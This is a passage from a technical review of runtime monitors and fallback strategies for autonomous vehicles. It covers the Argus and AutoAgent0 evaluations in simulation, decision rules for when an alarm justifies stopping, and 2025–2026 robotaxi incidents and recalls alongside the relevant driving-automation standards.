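Fallback-safe model predictive control, which Sinha and colleagues proposed in 2023, also accounts for perception errors. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a paper on recovering from planning failures, describes it as a calibrated perception monitor combined with a planner that always keeps a fallback feasible. Model predictive control plans several seconds of motion, carries out only the first fraction of a second, and then plans again. To keep a fallback feasible, such a planner can look for two plans that begin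 with the same action, one that continues towards the destination and one that ends in a safe state, such as being stopped on the hard shoulder.

The car then carries out the shared first action. If the monitor raises an alarm, the car follows the rest of the recovery plan, which is still possible because it has completed exactly the first step. Otherwise, the planner looks for a new pair of plans. If it finds none, the car can still follow the old recovery plan. This method makes the car drive more cautiously even when nothing is wrong, because the planner rules out any action that would leave the car without a recovery.

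In 2024 Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues paired a fast anomaly detector with a slower language model in a method called AESOP, so the car must stay safe while it waits for the language model's answer. *AutoAgent0* includes a version of AESOP adapted to the CARLA simulator. A small text encoder compares a description of the scene with stored descriptions of normal driving. If the scene is unusual, a language model chooses whether the car should continue driving normally or stop in one of several areas.

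The planner prepares a branch for every option. All branches share their first action, and the recovery branches share their actions for the whole reasoning delay, which the adaptation limits to one second. The car can therefore still reach any of the stopping areas when the answer arrives. At a steady 20 metres per second, the car travels 20 metres during a one-second wait, so a stopping area has to be at least 70 metres away instead of 50. If the answer is late or invalid, the car brakes.

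| Arrangement | What it can guarantee | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A recovery is possible whatever the learned controller outputs | The switch knows the car's situation, and the simple controller works as verified |
| Fallback-safe planning | A recovery plan exists at every step | The car moves as modelled, and the monitor detects perception errors before they spoil the recovery |
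| Fast detector with a language model | The recovery options remain reachable during the wait | The detector notices the anomaly, and the answer comes in time and is sensible |

The CARLA adaptation of AESOP does not provide the guarantee in the last row. It plans only three seconds ahead, with no proof that the car can stay safe beyond that.

### Argus: taking over from a hazardous plan

A monitor can also look for hazards directly in the controller's planned path. The monitor in *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) predicts where the car and other road users will be over the next three seconds and checks for overlaps. It gradually enlarges the vehicles' predicted outlines to allow for growing errors, up to twice the original size for other vehicles. It records a collision hazard if it predicts an overlap and the expected moment of impact is no later than the previous check predicted.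 It also detects when the car has stalled or is about to ignore a stop signal.

Argus takes over when four of the last five checks find a collision or stop-signal hazard. It returns control after 20 consecutive checks without a hazard, so that the two drivers don't keep swapping back and forth. Its fallback plans a way around fixed obstacles and sets the speed with the intelligent driver model, a formula for following another vehicle:

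acceleration = a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the desired speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, s* the target gap and Δv the closing speed. The car brakes hard when the real gap is much smaller than s*. Argus also treats pedestrians, obstacles and red lights as if they were vehicles ahead, and uses the lowest resulting speed. In a test on ten routes with the planner UniAD, following only the nearest vehicle led to 12.3 collisions per kilometre. Adding the other hazards eliminated the collisions, and planning around obstacles eliminated the stalls.

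The main test covered 220 routes in CARLA. Each cell shows the result without Argus, then with it.

| Controller | Routes completed without a violation | Collisions per km | Stalls per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 14.6% → 32.7% | 8.2 → 4.3 | 3.5 → 0.6 |
| UniAD | 14.1% → 39.6% | 10.7 → 4.9 | 2.3 → 0.6 |
| VAD | 17.3% → 39.1% | 10.7 → 5.2 | 3.1 → 0.9 |

These are large improvements, although the paper's headline figure overstates them. That figure is a 150% average increase in the driving score, which combines progress with penalties, when Argus is used. It averages a 54% gain on these routes with a 247% gain on 20 much longer ones, where the original scores were close to zero. On the long routes, VAD's score rose from 0.37 to 1.60 out of 100, and none of the controllers completed any route without a violation.

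Argus signalled for a takeover before 94% of violations, but collisions per kilometre fell by only about half. With perfect scene information from the simulator, it detected 97% of violations, and collisions fell by 57%. Better perception would have prevented few of the remaining collisions. Some alarms probably came too late, and sometimes the fallback may not have found a safe way out. About 36% of the takeovers were unnecessary, even on routes designed to be hazardous.

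Wang and colleagues argue that Argus keeps the car safe if its perception and its model of the car's motion are accurate, partly because it switches control in much less than one frame. But a fast switch doesn't shorten the braking distance. Argus looks three seconds ahead, which is 60 metres at 20 m/s. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s² takes 50 metres, which leaves 10 metres, or half a second, for detection.

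On the test computer, each check took about 365 milliseconds, mostly to build a top-down view from the camera images. Four checks in a row would take about 1.5 seconds, and the car would travel 29 metres in that time. Its total stopping distance, including those 29 metres, would be 79 metres. Braking at 8 m/s² would reduce the total to 54 metres, just within the 60 metres.

The fallback's settings are also unrealistic. The value of b, which is supposed to represent comfortable braking, is 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration due to gravity and more than ordinary tyres can provide. When the car approaches a stationary vehicle at 20 m/s, the formula gives a target gap of only 22.5 metres. This matters less at low speed. In the paper's examples of avoided violations, the car was travelling at about 5 m/s, and braking at 4 m/s² would stop it in just over 3 metres.

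In the ten-route test with UniAD, triggering a takeover after a single hazardous check caught every violation, but only 30% of the takeovers were necessary, and the car completed 30% of the routes successfully. Requiring four hazardous checks out of five still caught every violation and doubled the success rate to 60%. Requiring eight out of ten missed half of the violations, and the success rate fell to 20%. Ten routes are too few for exact rates, but a monitor that requires too much evidence can evidently act too late.

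Path checks also depend on predictions of what other road users will do. Hu and colleagues' software, which adjusts VAD's paths, checks each candidate path against only the most probable motion of every road user. When they checked against all motions with a probability of at least 10%, the share of cases in which no path passed rose from 11.2% to 22.6%. A stricter check is of limited use unless the car has a good alternative for when every path fails.

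### When stopping is the only alternative

AutoAgent0 was designed for cases in which every proposed path fails. It runs alongside an existing planner and uses a separate detector to build its own description of the scene. A set of fixed rules then scores each path:

S = N · D · P · (5T + 5E + 2L) / 12

N is 0 if the path leads to a collision within the checked period, D is 0 if it ends off the road, and P is 0 if it comes too close to hitting a pedestrian. Each of these terms multiplies the whole score, so good progress cannot make up for a zero. T measures the safety margin to other road users, E measures progress, and L measures lane keeping. A path needs a score of at least 0.43 to pass, which is slightly more than it can get when two of T, E and L are zero. A path with too small a margin to another vehicle can still pass with 7/12, or 0.58, if everything else is perfect.

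If no path passes, a vision-language model chooses from up to 15 types of manoeuvre, such as waiting, reversing or driving around an obstacle. A program tries different distances and speeds for the chosen manoeuvre, and the rules score each version. If every version fails, the model receives the reasons for the failures and chooses again. After a limited number of attempts, the car brakes.

*AutoAgent0* reports the results of adding its parts one at a time to SparseDriveV2, a learned planner. The tests used 200 CARLA routes, half of which contained unusual situations. In the second and third rows, braking was the only fallback.

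| Version | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With path checks | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With a better description of the scene | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| The same, with perfect scene information | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The path checks prevented 79% of the collisions, but the car completed slightly fewer routes. Rejecting a bad path stops the car without getting it past the obstacle, and a route counted as failed if the car did not finish within 180 seconds. Better information about the scene reduced both missed hazards and unnecessary stops.

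Recovery manoeuvres helped the car complete more routes but nearly tripled collisions compared with braking alone. A car that drives around an obstacle can hit something that a stationary car would not. Whether the version with recovery manoeuvres is better depends on how much worse a collision is than a blocked journey, which the success rate does not account for.

The paper also compares AutoAgent0 with other monitors on 160 of the routes. An uncertainty monitor slowed the car when the planner's scores did not clearly favour one path, which reduced the success rate from 63.8% to 46.3%. In one case it failed to intervene before the car hit a pedestrian, because the uncertainty did not stay high for three updates in a row. The AESOP adaptation had a success rate of 48.8%, or 61.3% with AutoAgent0's manoeuvres. The full AutoAgent0 reached 83.8%.

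The comparison shows that a poor fallback can make a monitored car less successful than an unmonitored one. It is weaker evidence about the rival methods, because AutoAgent0's developers built these versions of them, ran each route only once, and allowed a correction only if it improved the path's score under their own rules.

The language model's response time is also a problem. The simulator paused whenever the car waited for a recovery decision. In a separate timing test, Claude Opus 5, the model used in the main experiments, took a median of 4.7 seconds to answer. A car at 20 metres per second would travel 94 metres in that time, and it needs only 5 seconds to stop completely. On a real road, a separate safety system would have to stop the car first, and the language model could then help it get moving again.

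### When an alarm is worth acting on

A developer who knows the costs can calculate when to intervene. Let p be the probability that the car will fail if it continues. Let B be the harm that the fallback averts in a real failure, and C the cost of a needless fallback. Intervening gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile on average if

pB > (1 − p)C

Solving for p gives the alarm rule:

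p > C / (C + B)

If the benefit of avoiding a failure is 1,000 times the harm of a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the probability of failure exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Stopping is the right choice at that threshold even though most alarms would be false. In the earlier illustration with SelfOracle, where only one alarm in 55 is correct, acting on the alarms is worthwhile if the benefit is more than about 54 times the harm.

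C has to include the dangers the fallback creates, such as a rear-end collision or a stop that blocks traffic. B counts only the harm the fallback prevents. If the alarm comes so late that braking only reduces the impact speed, B shrinks and the threshold rises.

AutoAgent0's tests with different thresholds on 34 routes show the trade-off between these drawbacks. The collision counts below are calculated from the published rates.

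| Minimum score for a path | Collisions | Routes that ran out of time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 2 | 2 | 88.2% |
| 0.60 | 1 | 8 | 76.5% |
| 0.84 | 0 | 12 | 64.7% |

Raising the minimum from 0.43 to 0.84 avoided two collisions but left ten more cars stuck. This is worthwhile if a collision is more than five times as bad as getting stuck, which it usually would be on a public road. The success rate is higher at 0.43 because a crash and a stuck car count equally as failures. But with so few routes, a difference of two collisions could be due to chance.

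The rule needs a probability of failure. Developers have to estimate it from how often failures follow each score, because neither a novelty score nor a conformal threshold provides it.

Graded responses reduce C by starting with something less disruptive than a stop. Slowing down costs little if the alarm is false, but it also prevents less harm if the danger is real. Here is an example with invented costs:

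| Response | C | B | Better than continuing if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Stop | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% |

If a hazard is real, stopping averts 800 more units of harm than slowing down, but a needless stop causes 19 more than slowing down needlessly. Stopping is therefore better only if p, the probability that the hazard is real, exceeds 19/(19 + 800), or 2.3%. The car should continue normally when p is below 0.5%, slow down when it is between 0.5% and 2.3%, and stop when it is higher. If the car could only stop or continue, it should continue whenever p is below 2.0%.

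Slowing down early also shortens a later stop. Braking at 4 m/s², the car needs 24.5 metres to stop from 14 metres per second, compared with 50 metres from 20 metres per second. It also travels 6 metres less during each second of delay before braking. The monitor can use the extra time to collect more evidence before it triggers a stop.

The right thresholds also depend on where the car is. If a needless stop does 20 units of harm on a quiet street but 200 on a motorway, and a needed stop averts 1,000 units in both places, the risk threshold for stopping instead of continuing rises from 2.0% to 16.7%. A 5% risk would justify stopping on the street, but on the motorway the car should slow down or move towards the hard shoulder.

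## Fallbacks on public roads: incidents, practice and rules

Robotaxis on public streets already choose between driving on, slowing down and stopping. Recall filings describe cars that drove on when they should have stopped, and other reports describe cars that stopped and blocked the road. The companies disclose much less about the signals used to make these decisions.

### What companies disclose

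Waymo uses a second onboard system to check every path that its main driving system proposes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes it as a separate, AI-based layer that tests paths against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Like Argus, the layer checks the car's action rather than scoring novelty. The description includes no detection or false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't compare the layer with the monitors in published research.

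Waymo's cars can also ask a person for help. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that the cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but occasionally ask a human to confirm the choice. It is unclear from Waymo's account whether a measure of uncertainty, a fixed list of situations or something else triggers these requests.

NVIDIA pairs its learned model, Alpamayo, with a conventional driving system. At the CES trade show in January 2026, the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described an evaluator that lets Alpamayo drive when confidence in the model's ability to handle the situation is high, and otherwise switches to the conventional system. This resembles the Simplex arrangement, except that a Simplex switch depends on whether the car can still recover, not on whether the learned controller seems reliable. The evaluator's value depends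 on how it measures confidence, which Huang did not specify. Alpamayo's written reasoning would be a weak basis, since Yu and colleagues found a third of the sentences they examined unreliable.

Anyone can inspect openpilot, the driver-assistance program from comma.ai, because its code is public. Its network predicts the probability that the driver will soon intervene by braking (b), accelerating (g) or steering (s), for several periods up to ten seconds ahead. The program combines the three into the probability of any intervention:

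P = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − g)(1 − s)

With probabilities of 2%, 1% and 3% for the three kinds of intervention, P is 5.9%. The formula is exact only if the three are independent. The prediction resembles Kuhn's monitor for BMW test cars and has a similar weakness, because drivers also intervene when nothing is wrong. The network also outputs a standard deviation for its predicted path, but a single network's estimate of its own error can be far too small in a scene unlike its training data.

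Tesla's driver-assistance software now tries to recover from some errors before handing control to the driver. *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’* (Hurd, 2026), a journalist's account, describes this feature, called TOI Recovery after the warning "Take Over Immediately". Earlier versions handed over at once, but the new one keeps trying to drive while it waits for the driver to respond. Alex Roy, who took part in a drive from Los Angeles to New York without human intervention, told Hurd that the feature triggered twice and succeeded both times. Two recoveries are too few to estimate how often it works. The feature also makes takeover counts harder to interpret, because the number of handovers can fall without any drop in underlying errors.

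### A flood that the car detected

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo reported to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water it might be unable to cross, slowed down and drove on. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

In this case, the car detected the water but wrongly continued, so a more sensitive novelty score would not have helped. Waymo did not report how far away the water was when the car detected it, so the filing doesn't show whether a full stop was still possible. At 40 miles per hour, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 40 metres to stop, plus the distance it travels before the brakes act.

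The flood also shows a limit of graded responses. Slowing down reduces the damage in most collisions, but a car can lose control in deep water even at low speed. If slowing averts no harm, the car should go directly from driving normally to stopping once the risk is high enough. Slowing still helps at a distance, where it gives the car time to examine the water and stop before reaching it.

As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving in conditions where a faster road was more likely to be flooded. Even so, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May after cars entered flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

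### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles over how they handled construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company listed 13 cases in which cars entered freeway construction zones. The cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs, and those in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported 11 more incidents from the documents for a second recall in November.

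| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 | One car enters a construction zone in Phoenix |
| April 19 | Five cars do so in Phoenix |
| May 18 | Seven cars do so in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo installs new software |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight further closed-lane incidents |
| November 9 | Three more |

Waymo said that in the Bay Area cases its software failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards, or did both. A novelty alarm might help with the recognition failure if the closure looked unlike the training data, but it would help less with the prioritisation error. Waymo did not report how many cases had each cause.

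The June software improved recognition, changed the priorities, and made cars slow down when they detected they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also made more remote assistance available for cars that entered one. These changes did not eliminate the incidents. They may have lowered the rate, but that can't be determined from the counts without the number of freeway miles driven in each period. California's freeway ban followed on November 11. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles also cited an incident in which a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while they were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

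Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the United States and filed the second recall, which covered 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. As of late November it was still working on a permanent fix.

The filings describe how the cars behaved but don't mention a novelty score, so these incidents aren't evidence for or against novelty monitors.

### Smoke, and an officer hidden from view

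On June 20, an empty robotaxi from Amazon's Zoox drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. No cones blocked the road. According to Zoox's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with a remote worker's guidance. Zoox found no injuries and no other event of this kind, and recalled all 105 cars running the software.

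Smoke affects a large part of the image, as fog did in SelfOracle's tests, so reconstruction error might well rise. A useful alarm would have to come before the car entered the scene, and the fallback would need somewhere suitable to stop, unlike the place where Zoox's car stopped and then had to leave.

A car can also end a correct stop too soon. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision after a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. A monitor that judges each frame separately would handle this problem poorly, because the officer's instruction still applies while the officer is hidden. Argus waits for 20 clear checks before it returns control, but this rule would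 also fail if the officer stayed hidden for longer.

### Needless stops can injure people

False alarms can cause physical harm. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* summarises a TechCrunch investigation that linked dozens of injuries among Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2025 to sudden stops and other driving errors. The injuries included sprains and whiplash. The most common cause was abrupt braking, often for debris that was not there. The injury data are too incomplete to give a rate per mile or a value for C in the alarm rule.

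Crash statistics can make a fallback look harmless even when it stops a car in front of an ambulance. According to an opinion piece in Streetsblog, an independent study found that Waymo's robotaxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, but such figures leave out cars that obstruct emergency crews without hitting anything.

### The San Francisco power cut

On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, but the outage caused a surge in requests for human confirmation, which created a backlog. Waymo acknowledged that the delays added to congestion in some cases. It eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in groups.

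A queue can grow quickly under such conditions. Suppose a fleet normally sends 200 requests an hour and has staff to answer 600. During a power cut, 500 cars each meet ten dark lights an hour and ask for help at a fifth of them, which makes 1,000 requests an hour. After one hour, 400 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 40 minutes to reach the front. This happens even though the staff can handle three times the normal load, and even if each request is reasonable by itself.

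Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, noted that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the remote assistance system handles each car separately.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Waymo does not describe this update as a surprise score, but the same information could help any monitor that uses surprisal, because it changes the predicted probability of a dark traffic light. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, a dark light scores 9.2 nats. If half the lights in the district are known to have lost power, the same light scores 0.7 nats.

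### The mass stop in Wuhan

On the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to get out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some remained inside for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries.

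The police called the Wuhan stoppage a system failure and were still investigating the cause. Cheng (2026) reported in *System glitch halts Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan* that Apollo Go had issued no formal public response by April 3. A later Chinese column, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributed the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered each car's minimal-risk strategy. It also mentioned several rear-end collisions. The column gives no source for its explanation, so the cause remains uncertain.

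If the explanation is right, the loss of a shared service triggered the alarm, not the scene in front of any car. The roads could have been completely familiar and the controllers might have driven well, but the cars' fallback was to stop wherever they were.

### One event, a whole fleet

A false-alarm rate measured on one car can hide this danger. Suppose each of 1,000 robotaxis spends 0.1% of its time needlessly stopped. If the stops are independent, an average of one car is stopped at any moment, and there are almost never more than ten. If a shared event causes all the stops, the rate per car is the same, but the whole fleet is stopped at once for about nine hours a year.

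Simultaneous stops also do more harm per car, because 100 stopped cars can block the routes that tow trucks and ambulances need, whereas a single one delays the traffic behind it. C in the alarm rule therefore depends on what the other cars are doing, which a car can't determine from its own camera. An operator could limit the damage by sending cars to different parking places or by withdrawing them gradually, as Waymo eventually did in San Francisco.

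Failures to stop cluster in the same way. Twelve of the 13 construction-zone entries that Waymo listed in its first recall were on just two days. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so those 12 entries count as far fewer than 12 independent failures. But if the first car reports the closure, operators can route the others around it, even when no car's own monitor raises an alarm.

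### What a minimal risk condition requires

SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, describes the minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. At level 3, the system can rely on a human to take over on request. At level 4, it must be able to reach the minimal risk condition without a human. The standard defines terms and does not set a minimum level of safety.

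The definition of a minimal risk condition covers stopping in the current lane as well as pulling off the road. A car stopped on an urban expressway may therefore meet the definition, even though passengers are afraid to get out and the risk of other drivers running into the car may not be small.

UN Regulation 157 sets requirements only for automated lane keeping, in which a driver remains available. The system must recognise when it is about to leave its approved operating conditions and ask the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request and with braking of no more than 4 m/s². It must also react to an imminent collision without waiting for the driver.

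Ten seconds is long compared with the lead times in the monitor tests. At 130 kilometres per hour, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car that keeps its speed until the manoeuvre starts travels 361 metres in that time and another 163 while braking at 4 m/s², a total of 524 metres. A monitor that warns three seconds before a crash can trigger emergency braking, but it can't support an orderly handover.

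In January 2026, a UN working party completed the draft of a broader regulation on automated driving systems, which is meant to also cover driverless vehicles. A final vote is planned for June. The draft relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and reporting once vehicles are in use. It also requires systems to respond safely when they reach the limits of their operating conditions.

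### Standards for failures without a fault

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a component failure. For example, a camera network may work as built and still fail to recognise smoke. The standard classifies situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them, and it aims to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazards. After June 20, a smoke-covered fire scene was a known hazard for Zoox, so the company could write a test for it. A novelty score is attractive mainly for hazards that nobody has listed yet.

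Developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI components in road vehicles, have to justify their data, their tests and the measures that limit the effect of errors. A runtime monitor can be one of those measures, but the developer has to argue that it is suitable.

None of these UN, ISO and SAE documents requires a novelty or surprise score. They set goals for behaviour or for the safety argument, and leave the choice of signal to the developer. A company could comply using only map limits, weather data and path checks.

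The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving yet. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reported that the country's top auto safety official warned in July 2026 of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. NHTSA aims to finish its competency standards before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to TTNews' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*. The Streetsblog piece, which is an outside proposal and not a draft rule, suggests that these standards test whether a car recognises situations outside its normal experience and then takes a safe default action. Such a test would come close to requiring some kind of novelty detection.

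The California DMV requires most applicants for a deployment permit to certify at least 50,000 miles of autonomous testing on public roads. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is 2,000 hours. If a particular kind of failure never occurred in that time, it could still happen as often as once every 670 hours, at 95% confidence. Mileage alone therefore can't show that a fallback handles rare events.

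China has drafted a mandatory safety standard that addresses the failure suspected in Wuhan. According to the Chinese column, the version completed in June 2026 requires a car to be able to choose a reasonable response with its onboard systems when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. This would rule out a design that depends on a remote worker to make the car safe. Whether stopping in a live lane counts as reasonable would depend on how regulators apply the standard.
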